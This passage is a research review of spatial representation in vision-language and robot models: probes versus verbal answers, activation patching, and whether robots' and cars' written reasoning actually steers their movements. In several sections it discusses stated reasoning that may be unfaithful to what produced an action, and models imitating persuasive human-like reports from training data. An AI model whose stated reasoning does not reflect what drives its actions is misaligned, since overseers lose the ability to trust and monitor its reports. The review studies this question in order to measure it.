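*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much wider gap. The researchers gave models 250 written routes (e.g. three steps forward, then two to the left) and asked whether each led back to its start. In Emu3, a model trained on text and images, a probe could tell whether a route ended ahead of or behind the start with 0.904 accuracy, yet the paper reports that Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that a missing representation can't explain its failure.

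This evidence is much weaker than it appears, because the probe and the question were about different things. The researchers could train the probe only on the 126 routes that ended ahead of or behind the start. None of those routes led back to the start, so the correct answer to the question was always "no". Knowing whether a route ended ahead or behind doesn't help answer that question. The probe's score also has a high baseline, since always choosing the more common direction would be right 67% of the time.

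A second probe, which bears more directly on the question, predicted whether a route ended further from its start than the median route did. It was right 76.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it recovered a modest amount of information.

The 0.904 is also suspicious because of the layer it came from. For Emu3, the probe for ahead or behind worked best at the embedding layer, the start of the network. A model has to combine all the steps to work out where a route ends, and it is hard to see how Emu3 could have combined them that early. The probe may instead have picked up on which words a route contained, such as "forward" or "backward".

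The 12–18% figure is also well below the roughly 50% that a model would get by guessing between the two possible answers. Emu3 must often have given no usable answer, or leaned towards the wrong one. Elsewhere the same paper reports its accuracy on these routes as 41.6%, still below chance. Accuracy fell to 0.0% when the researchers removed a direction that separates text from images from the model's early layers. A model that lost only spatial information should still get about half right by guessing, so these scores partly measure whether the model gives a valid answer.

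A fair test would be to ask Emu3 directly whether the route ends ahead of or behind the start, and compare its answers with a probe's predictions of the same thing. Another probe, trained only on how often each direction word occurs, could show how much of the 0.904 requires tracking the route.

### When does a position reach the answer?

A gap between what a probe finds in a model and the model's answer could arise because the model encodes a position but the encoding never affects the answer. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) used direction patching to test when such encodings affect the answer. They showed ten VLMs photographs and asked which quarter of the picture an object was in, giving four lettered options.

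They began by recording the activations for the word that names the object, such as "dog", at each layer they tested. They averaged these separately for objects in each quarter of the picture, which gave four average codes per layer, a coarser version of the spatial IDs that Kang and colleagues found. Then they took a photograph with the object in one quarter (the source) and edited the activations h for its name to point to another (the target):

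h′ = h + 5(C_target − C_source).

Here C is the average code for a quarter at that layer. To avoid circularity, they computed the averages from photographs other than the ones they edited. After the edit, they ran the rest of the network and noted which of the four letters it ranked highest. They then repeated this with random changes of the same size and subtracted the share of cases in which those also produced the target letter.

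When the prompt asked for only a letter, edits in the earliest layers had almost no effect in any model. Edits in the middle and later layers made the target letter win more often than random changes did, by up to 33 percentage points in Janus-Pro-7B, 16 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 9 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Wang and Xu interpret this as a delay, in which a model encodes the position early but the encoding influences the answer only many layers later.

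However, they didn't measure the early codes and instead rely on Kang and colleagues for the claim that the codes exist. But Kang and colleagues' results also suggest that the position reaches the object's name only in the middle layers. If so, an earlier edit might fail because the true position arrives later and overrides it. Training a probe on the name at every layer would show whether there is really a delay between when the code appears and when the model uses it.

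### The effect of asking for reasoning

Wang and Xu next replaced the request for a letter with "Let's think step by step". In eight of the ten models, the effect of the edit fell below one percentage point. It was still 12 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4 in InternVL2.5. One possible interpretation is that reasoning in words keeps a model from using what it has seen.

But the test checked the ranking of the four letters at the very start of the reply, when a model about to reason wouldn't be expected to give a letter yet. To check this, Wang and Xu let three models write their reasoning, then repeated the edit just before each gave its letter. This raised the target letter's score in all three. When they let models write complete replies, edits towards the wrong quarters still reduced accuracy by 13 to 16 points in the models whose reasoning otherwise led to reasonable answers. The position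 code evidently still affects answers when a model is asked to reason, even if it doesn't change the first ranking.

Timing is only part of the explanation. The prompt that asked the model to describe where it saw the object also called for a description before the letter, yet the edit changed the ranking in all ten models, by 2 to 40 points. The wording of the prompt affects how strongly the code influences the answer, which is another reason not to treat one answer as a complete measure of what a model encodes.

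The study's largest effect, 40 points, was in Janus-Pro-7B, but the edits didn't change this model's accuracy at all when it wrote complete replies. In the other nine models, edits towards the wrong quarters cut accuracy by 8 to 21 points when the prompt asked for only a letter. Wang and Xu suspect that Janus-Pro-7B produces its replies through a pathway that their edits don't reach. It's also possible that none of the four letters was its most likely next word, in which case the edit could have reordered the letters without affecting what the model wrote.

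These experiments show whether a code influences an answer, but they don't show that the code is right when the answer is wrong. Wang and Xu could test that by checking, for each photograph their models got wrong, whether the activations for the object's name are closer to the average code for the true quarter or to the one for the quarter the model chose. If the activations were usually closer to the code for the true quarter, the models would be encoding the correct positions even when their answers were wrong.

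Like the spatial IDs, these codes give an object's place in a picture, which isn't enough to guide a robot's reach.

### Answers that beat the probe

A model's answers are sometimes more accurate than a linear probe. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using Qwen3-VL-4B and photographs of objects. The model picked the right colour out of four 90.0% of the time, while a probe trained on 16 images of each colour was right 55.0% of the time. The model was also more accurate on material (89.5% to 63.6%), shape (74.2% to 51.9%) and activity (90.2% to 80.3%). The probe was more accurate only at naming objects (86.8% to the model's 82.3%).

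With so few examples, the probe mostly picks up what is most prominent in the activations, which is the kind of object, so its results don't show that the model answers questions about colour without encoding colour. The probes for driving speed had thousands of examples, so some gaps between what probes recover and what models report may be large partly because researchers had enough data to train a good probe.

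None of these comparisons involved position. The closest case is in the driving study, where answers sometimes scored higher than the probe on the other vehicle's speed. With one image, Qwen3-VL's answers scored 42.0 and the probe 25.6, the widest such margin. This is weak evidence because the answers were less than 10 points above guessing. GPT-OSS-20B's moves through the grid worlds are better evidence, since they drew on more accurate information than the probes recovered.

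Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a related mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B. Removing one direction from a single layer reduced the model's accuracy on questions about arrangements of coloured objects by 75.7 points. Yet a probe limited to that direction distinguished route questions from logic questions with only 54.0% accuracy, compared with an average of 82.5% for random directions. A direction can therefore strongly affect a model's answers even if a probe decodes little from it. But the probe only had to identify the type of question, so the result doesn't show that the direction lacks spatial information.

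De Senneville and colleagues' own method could make the comparison with answers fairer, because it needs no labels. Instead of training a probe from scratch, they approximate how the model itself turns an image into an answer. The score for a candidate answer t is

zₜ = wₜ · J(v − v₀).

Here v is the average activation over the object's image patches, and v₀ is the average of v over a few example images. J describes how small changes in v change the model's internal state just before it answers, and wₜ is the weights the model uses to score the word t. With 16 images per colour, this method identified the colour 72.5% of the time, much better than the trained probe but worse than the model.

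Because the method copies the model's way of reading an image, it can't reveal information that the model's answers leave out. It could help explain a gap that a trained probe has found between the model's internal information and its answers. If the method and the probe found the same direction for a car's speed and the answers were still wrong, the error would probably come from a later step that turns the estimate into words. If they found different directions, the model would be basing its answers on something other than the best available estimate. The method would need changes before it could be used for position, since it averages over the object's patches and assumes that the answer doesn't depend on where the object is.

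### Testing movement and report together

When a probe recovers more accurate spatial information from an agent's activations than the agent gives in its answers, that doesn't show that the agent uses the information to move. To test this, researchers would have to run something like the corridor experiment, editing the position encoded in the agent's activations and measuring both its movement and its answers.

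None of the studies described so far does this, though others may have. Editing MolmoBot's belief about its wrist angle changed its movement, but nobody asked MolmoBot about its wrist. Kang and colleagues, and Wang and Xu, edited positions but measured only answers. Winter and colleagues compared probes with answers, but they didn't edit the activations or let any model drive.

Alpamayo-1.5 would be a good candidate for the missing experiment, at least for speed, because its action expert and its language output both draw on the activations of the same VLM. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h, the right speed for the road, and a researcher changes the speed encoded in those activations to 40 km/h. If the action expert uses the encoded speed, it should plan to slow down by about 10 km/h. If the model's answer to a question about its speed also depends on it, that answer should be 40 km/h.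 The possible combinations of results would mean the same as they do for the corridor robot.

If the action expert also received the car's speed from a sensor, the edit could have no effect on the planned path even if the action expert normally relied on the images too. And if a model sorts its own speed into three classes as poorly as Alpamayo-1.5 does, its answers might not reflect a 10 km/h change, whatever its activations encoded. Fine-tuning would make the answers accurate enough to test, but it might also create a new link between the encoded speed and the answers. The researcher would therefore have to run the edit before and after fine-tuning and check that its effect on the planned path stayed the same.

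## Does a robot's stated reasoning steer its movements?

When someone asks a robot where it is, the answer usually doesn't affect what the robot does next. But before they move, some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a short text about the scene and the next step, which researchers call stated reasoning or chain of thought. The part of the network that computes the movement receives this text along with the camera images. If the robot acts on the text, the text is part of the mechanism that moves the arm, not a separate report about it.

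Stated reasoning is also easier to experiment on than activations. A researcher can replace a few words, leave everything else alone and see whether the robot moves differently.

### Writing before moving

Michał Zawalski and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as embodied chain of thought (ECoT). Language models already solved multi-step problems better when they wrote out the intermediate steps. Zawalski's team trained a version of OpenVLA so that, before producing a movement, it would restate its task, write a plan, name the current step and a direction for the arm, and give the positions of the gripper and nearby objects in the image. Much of this text is a verbal report about space.

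People could also improve the robot's behaviour by correcting its written reasoning. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, cite a result from the ECoT work that corrections raised the success rate from 32% to 80%. So what a robot writes can affect how it moves. But a correction may change both the robot's goal and where it looks for things, and the two success rates don't separate these effects.

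A reasoning VLA works in two stages, which can be written as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o).

Here o is everything the robot receives, including the images and the instruction. The model first writes text, z, and then chooses a movement, a. DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model with 2.9 billion parameters, takes about 1.5 seconds to write its text and a tenth of a second to compute the next ten movements.

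The last term of the formula contains both the text (z) and the images and instruction (o), so the movement can depend on either or both, and the model doesn't have to use the text it wrote.

### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that actually produced the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe scenes might make a network better at recognising objects, and so better at grasping them, even if the descriptions don't affect its movements. A review of 105 papers on language in embodied agents, *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), similarly warns that a robot's success doesn't show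 how much the words contributed, because success depends on the whole system.

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by an intervention. Their driving model writes a description of the scene (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a manoeuvre (z₃), such as "keep lane", before it plans a path a. For the manoeuvre, their condition amounts to

p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o) = p(a | z₃′).

The term do(z₃ = z₃′) means that a researcher overwrites the manoeuvre with a different one, z₃′, while the car still receives the same images. The right-hand side doesn't contain o, so the path must depend only on the new text. If the images show a straight road and the researcher changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right. If it keeps to its lane, the images are affecting the path other than through the text. When the researcher overwrites an earlier part of the text, the model should rewrite the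 later parts to match and then act on them.

Taken literally, this condition is too strict for any useful driving system. "Turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is or how sharply the road bends, so a car that used images only to produce such text, and then steered by the text alone, would hit something. A weaker, more realistic condition is that the text determines which manoeuvre the car makes and the images determine its exact path. The text could then be faithful to the car's decision without ever describing the spatial model that shapes its path.

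### When the words and the movement agree

Interventions are hard to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues use consistency checks instead. They check whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. They prove that faithful reasoning, as they define it, would pass every check by a perfect judge.

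The proof assumes that each part of the text follows sensibly from the one before. A car that always turned left after writing "turn right" would fail the checks even though it was acting on its text. But if a model interprets words in their ordinary sense, a mismatch suggests that something other than the text determined the path.

A car can pass the checks even if its text didn't determine its path. Suppose a tree has fallen across the road. One part of the network plans a swerve directly from the images, while another writes that a tree is blocking the lane and the car should move over. The text matches the path, but the car would have swerved even if the network had written nothing.

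Foutter and colleagues also examined how closely text and driving improve together in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of driving VLAs. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with one trained further with reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version planned a path closer to the expert driver's.

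Sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the newer version's text. But it also improved where both texts were wrong and where the older version's text was better. Accuracy along the road improved whether or not the text fitted the scene, as long as the two texts were similar. So driving can improve without better text. The text may still affect the path, because reinforcement learning may have taught the model to carry out the same words more precisely. The groups being compared are also small, because the 200 scenes were split into so many categories.

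To train for consistency, the researchers built a critic called Pinocchio, a small VLM that checks each of the five links. They used its judgements as a reward, along with a reward for accurate paths. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, where the model hadn't trained, 61.4% of outputs passed all five checks, compared with 27.7% before reinforcement learning and 43.4% after training on path accuracy alone. The consistency-trained model's path error was about 4% larger than that of the model trained only on path accuracy.

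Training on path accuracy alone raised consistency by almost 16 points, even though it never rewarded consistency. A sensible path is easier to match to a sensible text, so the score can rise without the text having any more influence on the path. Another version, trained with a reward based on swapping in different reasoning, scored 43.9%, barely more than with path training alone. Google's Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and graded the final models, so some of the 61.4% may come from learning Gemini's criteria for consistency. The critic also measures only whether the images, text and path agree, so it can't show what caused the path.

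The evidence that this training helps in dangerous situations is weak. The researchers edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes and checked whether the text and the path both responded appropriately. The consistency-trained model succeeded in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%, a difference of about two scenes. The edits also change the images, so the text and the path could each be responding to the images without the text affecting the path.

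### Repairing the reasoning

Trinh and colleagues changed the text itself. They tested DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks from LIBERO-Goal, part of a standard set of robot-arm tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, which includes a stove, a cabinet, a bowl and a wine bottle, so the images don't show whether the robot should turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate. The robot has to get its goal from words.

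The experimenters corrupted the instruction, the reasoning or both by replacing every object name with another, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese". The table shows the average success rate over the ten tasks.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3 |
| Correct | Corrupted | 76.5 |
| Corrupted | Written by the model from the corrupted instruction | 11.5 |
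| Corrupted | Correct | 59.3 |

A corrupted instruction normally misleads the model both directly and through the reasoning it writes from that instruction. The repair experiment in the last row corrects only the reasoning. This raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, recovering 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points that had been lost.

Before running the repair, Trinh and colleagues registered a prediction that it would leave a loss of only 5 to 15 points, because they expected the reasoning to identify the target almost by itself. The result contradicted that prediction, and it also ruled out the opposite view, that the reasoning has no effect on the movement. The instruction also appears to affect the movement by a route other than the reasoning.

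The 38 points may not all come from that other route, since two contradictory texts may impair performance regardless of their content. The 47.8 points are also ambiguous, because the repair both removed wrong reasoning and added correct reasoning. The researchers point out that pairing the corrupted instruction with no reasoning would separate these effects. If success rose to nearly 59.3% without any reasoning, most of the benefit would have come from removing the wrong reasoning.

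The repair also helped some tasks much more than others. It raised the success rate from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack.

### A goal or a location?

In this experiment the reasoning text must have supplied the goal, because the images couldn't and the instruction gave the wrong one. The text didn't need to supply a location. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning does mention positions, such as "right-middle" for the stove's knob, but the model can find the stove in the images once it has the word "stove".

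Five recorded attempts at turning on the stove are consistent with this. The instruction was correct, but the reasoning named another object in place of the stove. When that object was a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, the robot still turned on the stove. When it was the cream cheese, which was in the scene, the robot went after the cream cheese. In one attempt the reasoning included turning the cream cheese's knob. With so few attempts, this is only a hint that the model looks for the object named in the reasoning and follows the instruction if it can't find that object.

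In a separate experiment on 40 tasks, Trinh and colleagues reversed the direction words in the reasoning, so that "left" became "right" and "top" became "bottom". Success changed by no more than 2.5 points on any of the four groups of tasks. They conclude that the model uses its visual input, rather than its text, to determine direction.

That is plausible, but the instruction was correct throughout, so the model may not have needed the text. The same edit also changed "open" to "close", which reverses the goal of some tasks, yet it did little harm. A better test would combine this edit with the repair experiment, by giving the robot a corrupted instruction and reasoning that names the right objects but reverses their positions. If success still reached about 59%, the repair would have worked through the goal alone, whereas a lower rate would mean the robot was using the written positions.

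Direction words can have little effect on movement even when they come from the user. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) compares movements after a correction such as "lower" with movements after its opposite. In failed attempts by publicly available VLAs, the two differed by a median of 0.21 cm in the requested direction, compared with 1.74 cm in models trained specially for such instructions. So training can strengthen the link between direction words and movement, and a negative result for DeepThinkVLA may not apply to other models.

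### Correcting a car and a robot arm

If stated reasoning steers movement, correcting its errors should improve behaviour. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepThinkVLA and with Alpamayo 1.5, the model that the driving study found to be poor at reporting speeds. The researchers trained a separate model to predict, from the images and the unfinished reasoning, whether the finished reasoning would be correct. When it predicted an error, it made the VLA more likely to choose words that led to correct reasoning, without changing the VLA's weights.

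In Alpamayo, a vision-language model judged 90.0% of the corrected texts to be right, compared with 75.9% without correction. The car's driving also changed. In one scene, it approached a junction with a green light for going straight and a yellow left-turn arrow. It generated an instruction to accelerate. When the researchers replaced this with text about the arrow and a decision to stop, the car planned to slow down, and the average distance between its planned path and the correct one fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

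The new text changed both the car's description of the lights and its decision, so the words "decelerate to a stop" alone may have changed how the car moved. A test with text that described the yellow arrow but left out the decision would show whether the car also acts on its description of its surroundings.

Across 300 difficult simulated drives, collisions fell from 46 to 32 with correction. But the researchers chose those drives because the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 m from the right path. If the car's performance varies from run to run, it would probably do better on a second attempt even without correction. On the other 588 drives, the published percentages imply that collisions rose slightly with correction, from 98 to 104.

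Correction made the car write about braking 2.2 times as often, and the total slowing after these statements was 2.9 times as large. If the extra statements had no effect on the driving, they should have added little slowing. Some may have come when the car was going to brake anyway, but it also exceeded the reference speed by less on average (2.27 m/s, down from 2.57). Together with the turn-arrow example, this is reasonably good evidence that Alpamayo's text affects its speed.

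With DeepThinkVLA, by contrast, correcting the text raised the accuracy of its statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2% but didn't improve its success rate, which went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 attempts. The text evidently still affected the movements, because the outcome changed in 145 attempts, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures.

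Karnik and colleagues then ran 100 attempts with each of several replacement texts. The instruction stayed correct.

| Reasoning given to the robot | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 86 |
| Corrected | 89 |
| Statements about holding objects reversed | 87 |
| Wrong objects named | 87 |
| Spatial statements reversed | 88 |
| Intended actions reversed | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| None | 91 |

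None of these differences is statistically significant. The replacement texts changed the gripper's commands in 19–27% of the edited steps, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful text. Wrong object names did no detectable harm here, unlike in Trinh and colleagues' experiments, which used different edits and many more attempts. Their tasks in the single shared scene also depended more on words than most tasks do.

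The researchers also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the generated text. When DeepThinkVLA wrote that it would grasp or release something, the gripper moved the stated way over the next ten steps 9.0% of the time, the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and not noticeably the rest of the time. The lack of movement is weak evidence of a mismatch, because the robot may still be reaching for the object it is about to grasp, but movement in the opposite direction is stronger evidence.

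With corrected text, the gripper moved in the stated direction more often (14.0%) and in the opposite direction less often (10.4%). But it moved about as often overall as before, and the success rate didn't improve. The correction may have only made the text a better description of movements the robot was going to make anyway, which would raise consistency without making the reasoning more faithful.

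### A correct plan and the wrong movement

A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues trained a reasoning version of the VLA π0 to write out its plan, the steps it had finished and the next step. On familiar tasks its plans could be 100% accurate, and most of its failures came from its movements. In one example it planned to pick up a tin of soup but picked up the cream cheese.

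Wu and colleagues describe this as a lack of faithfulness, but they define faithfulness as a match between the plan and the outcome, not as whether the text caused the movement. If a robot reaches for the soup because of its plan and then drops the tin, the outcome doesn't match the plan. A robot that never used its plan might still match it by picking up the soup out of habit. It would be informative to count wrong grasps and fumbles separately, since grasping the cream cheese suggests a wrong target and fumbling the soup suggests poor control.

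To fix this, the researchers had the model propose ten series of movements and simulate the results. A VLM then compared the results with the plan, and the robot carried out the first series that matched. This improved success by up to 15 percentage points on new combinations of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, still more than 17 points above the next-best method.

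With this addition, the plan does affect the movement, because the VLM would select a different series of movements if the plan were different. This influence comes from the selection step, and the plan may not affect what happens inside the VLA. The plan still doesn't need to include the soup's location. The VLA has to find the soup, and the VLM rejects attempts that end with the wrong object in the gripper.

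### One network talks and another moves

Some robots have separate networks for language and for movement. What their words can reveal depends on what passes between the two.

In Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini Robotics 1.5, a model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 talks with the user, makes a plan and sends each step in ordinary language to a VLA. The VLA then writes its own reasoning before it moves the robot. According to the report, this reasoning makes the robot better at multi-step tasks and easier to understand. The better performance means the reasoning is functional, but finding out whether it is faithful would take a test like those on DeepThinkVLA.

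A message from planner to VLA is stronger evidence of what steers the robot than an answer to a user's question, because the message is an input to the network that moves the robot. If the planner sends "pick up the mug", an engineer can read the message in a log, change "mug" to "bowl" and see whether the arm goes elsewhere. But the message shows only the goal that the VLA received. The VLA works out the mug's position from its own images, and the planner may not have access to that position.

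Helix, which the company Figure announced in February 2025 for its humanoid robots, passes numbers rather than sentences between its two networks. According to Figure's announcement, a VLM with seven billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second and condenses them into a list of numbers. A network with 80 million parameters uses that list, along with camera images and the robot's joint positions, to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

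If someone asked such a VLM what the robot was doing, its answer and the list of numbers would be two outputs of the same network. They might agree because they draw on the same activations, but the answer wouldn't move the hand. The answer could also be out of date, because at eight updates a second, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 12.5 cm between updates, while the smaller network corrects its path 25 times.

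Researchers could test how much a robot like this relies on spatial information that its descriptions don't include. They could move a cup while the hand was reaching for it, giving the smaller network the new image but still showing the VLM the old one. Then they could ask the VLM where the cup was. If the hand reached the cup's new position while the VLM described the old one, the smaller network would be using a more accurate position than the robot could report. If the hand went to the old position, it would have been guided by the VLM's estimate, and the robot's description would be a much better guide to its movements.

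## Why are these tests harder to interpret in systems trained on language?

The blind agents in simulated houses never received any text, so whatever their memories held about a house came from moving around in it. A VLM is trained on a vast amount of writing by people who knew where they were. When it describes its position accurately, or a probe reads a position from its activations, the information may come from that writing, from the prompt, or from something the agent wrote earlier.

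### Fluent talk about position

Suppose the household robot says it went down the hall, turned left and stopped beside the kitchen counter. Novels, driving directions and transcripts of text adventure games contain many sentences like this. A model can learn from them that descriptions of entering a kitchen often mention a counter, so it could produce the sentence without any estimate of where the robot is.

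In a 2023 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch described a similar difficulty with tests for feelings in AI. They call it the gaming problem in a passage reprinted by YFile (2023). A system that feels nothing can draw on human-written training data to imitate the behaviour that persuades people it has feelings, without intending to deceive them. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says nobody has to worry that a mouse knows what humans find persuasive, whereas a language model's training data may contain everything it needs to persuade them.

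The problem is less serious for position than for feelings, because researchers can check a stated position against the simulator's record, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a system feels pain. Training text can teach a model to say "I'm three metres from the door", but it doesn't contain the robot's current distance from a particular door. If a robot's stated distances are right in hundreds of new rooms, it must be getting information about those rooms from a source other than its training text.

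A robot that keeps an accurate internal estimate of its position and steers by it has a spatial model, even if this is called imitation. Pain is different, because imitating every outward sign of it would not show whether a system felt any.

Knowledge from text can still inflate a score. Kitchens are often next to dining rooms, so a model may correctly guess what is behind a door it has never opened. It may also have been trained on textbook accounts of Tolman's mazes, so when asked what it would do if its usual path were blocked, it could give the answer expected of an animal with an internal map. A good baseline is to ask the same model the same questions without the robot's observations, which shows how many it can answer from general knowledge.

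### Geography learned from text

Probes have a similar weakness. In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models place names and trained linear probes on the activations. The probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of places that were not in their training data. Llama 2 has no body, so it must have learned this geography from text.

This matters for tests in real places, such as the virtual copy of Akihabara. For example, a probe on the activations of a VLM guiding a robot through central Paris might recover the robot's latitude and longitude. But if the robot has just passed a sign for the Louvre, the probe could be reading the museum's location instead. A poster of the Eiffel Tower would help to separate the two explanations. If the decoded position jumps three kilometres when the poster comes into view, the probe is reading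 the location the model associates with the picture, not the robot's position.

Invented environments with random layouts and made-up names remove most of this knowledge, but the prompt can still reveal the agent's position, as it did when GPT-OSS-20B received a complete grid at every move. Researchers therefore also need to withhold the agent's coordinates and make its position depend on the order of its movements. An agent that goes forward three squares, turns left and goes forward two ends up three squares ahead of its start and two to the left. If the two distances are swapped, it ends up two ahead and three to the left. The descriptions of both routes contain the same words and numbers, so a probe that detects only which words occurred will give the same answer for both.

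Even when a model tracks a route, the activations it uses may have come from training on text or images rather than from controlling a body. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this by removing from a model's activations the direction that separates text from images. In Chameleon-7B, which was trained on both, accuracy on written route questions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logic questions rose by 5.6. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable text-only model, lowered accuracy on the route questions by only 2 points. This suggests Chameleon's reliance on the direction came from its training on images.

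The Qwen models gave a different result. In the text-only models that correspond to the Qwen VLMs, removing such a direction already harmed spatial tasks about 18 to 34 points more than logic tasks. A researcher who finds such a direction in a VLA should therefore check whether the same network had it before robot training. If it did, the robot's movements did not create the direction, though the robot may still use it.

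A model may fail in an invented environment simply because everything about it is unfamiliar. Ordinary rooms in unusual arrangements, such as a bath in the hall and the oven upstairs, would be a useful intermediate case.

### An agent's own notes

Many agents also keep a written log of what they have seen and done. Guo and colleagues found that in 76 of the 105 papers they reviewed, language made information about the world or the agent available to later decisions. An agent's log is both a verbal report and the agent's memory, which makes it harder to say what counts as internal.

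The blind agents had a separate memory that Wijmans and colleagues could copy into another agent. A typical transformer has no separate memory. Between steps, it keeps only its context (the text and images in its input) and the activations it has already computed from them. If it writes "I have passed three doors" and later uses that sentence to decide where to stop, the count is in the text. But what the network computes from that count, such as that the goal is three doors further on, may still be a spatial model.

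An experiment could show how much an agent depends on its notes. Suppose a robot has to stop at the sixth door in a hotel corridor of identical, unnumbered doors, and it writes down a running count. After the third door, a researcher changes "three" to "four" in its log. If the robot relies on its notes, it will stop at the fifth door. If it recounts the doors in its earlier camera images, it will stop at the sixth. The researcher can then delete the notes, and in a further run the older images too, to see what the robot can do without them.

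A researcher who deletes words from the robot's log has to run the network again on the edited log, because the stored activations for those words may contain information that the words don't. For example, when the robot wrote "three", the activations at that word may also have encoded the robot's distance from the end of the corridor. The researcher can also keep the words but replace their stored activations with ones computed without the camera images. If the robot then stops in the wrong place, but stops in the right place after a similar replacement that preserves the image information, the original activations must have carried useful information that the robot never wrote down.

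The robot may also disregard a false note because it doesn't fit the rest of the context. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, put unrelated words such as "bread" into Claude models' replies and asked whether they had meant to say them. The models usually said the word was an accident. They were more likely to accept it as intended when Lindsey also added a representation of the word to their activations from before the reply. So some models check their recorded words against earlier activations. If the hotel robot ignores the altered count, the researcher should ask a copy of it whether the count is right. A correct objection would show that the network has another source for the number of doors, but not whether that source is a lasting map or the old images.

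Guo and colleagues' figures suggest how often researchers make such checks. In 97 of the 105 papers, researchers changed something derived from language and measured the effect on behaviour. In 76, they checked whether the language-derived information matched the environment or the robot's physical limits. Both checks are necessary because an agent can ignore accurate information or rely on false information.

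### Characters and squares

A model that navigates badly from a picture of a map may have misread the picture. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) gave three VLMs images of 15 × 15 grids and asked them to write out which cells were filled. In one version, the images showed a hash character for each filled cell and a full stop for each empty one, so the models had to read the characters by sight. In the other, the cells were black and white squares without gridlines.

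Levental scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of cells marked as filled that really were) with recall R (the share of filled cells that the model marked):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Model | F1, characters (%) | F1, squares (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4 | 29.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8 | 28.7 |

Claude and Gemini scored only slightly better than chance on squares overall. The published figures imply that about 27% of all cells were filled, so a model that marked the right number of cells at random would also score about 27%. Gemini averaged 68% on the five emptiest grids and then failed on the fuller ones, so its low overall score wasn't simply due to an inability to see squares.

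In a smaller test on three grids, Levental wrote a 1 or 0 inside each square. These labels raised Claude's score to 79.6% and Gemini's to 85.7%. ChatGPT's published score also rose, from about 39% to 51%, although Levental writes that the labels made it worse. The labels seem to help all three models, but by very different amounts.

Levental suggests that VLMs behave as if they have a good pathway for locating text and a poor one for other shapes. The results fit this, but it may also be easier to copy characters than to translate squares into them. Asking for a list of coordinates in both versions would help test this, as would using squares that don't merge into larger black areas. Gridlines raised Claude's score only to 32.6%, so merging probably isn't the main cause. Levental ran each condition only once per model in the main experiment.

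The result is a reason not to treat performance on character grids as a measure of how well an embodied agent finds its way around a room. It also complicates tests in real buildings. A robot may keep track of how far along a hotel corridor it is just by reading the room numbers, so researchers should cover them up. When they use drawn maps, they can first ask the model to copy each map, then score its routes separately on the maps it copied correctly, because misreading the picture can't explain a bad route on those maps.

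### Can a language model report its internal states?

Comparing an agent's words with its activations assumes that the agent can draw on those activations when it speaks. Lindsey tested this by planting internal states whose content he already knew. He recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about a particular word, then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a code for the chosen word. He added this code to the model's activations in a new conversation, told the model that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether it had detected one.

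With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly identified the word on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. On successful trials it reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own reply. Lindsey calls the requirement that a model not rely on such inferences internality. It would be useful for spatial reports too, because a robot that works out where it is by rereading its log hasn't shown that it can report an internal estimate.

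Lindsey also checked whether the added codes simply made the models more likely to say yes, and found that they didn't increase yes answers to unrelated questions. But the models' ability to recognise injected thoughts depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it seemed to recognise an injected thought in 2 of 50 trials. He warns that models can learn from human text how to sound introspective, and that they may invent details, such as an injected thought feeling "overly intense", even when they identify the word correctly.

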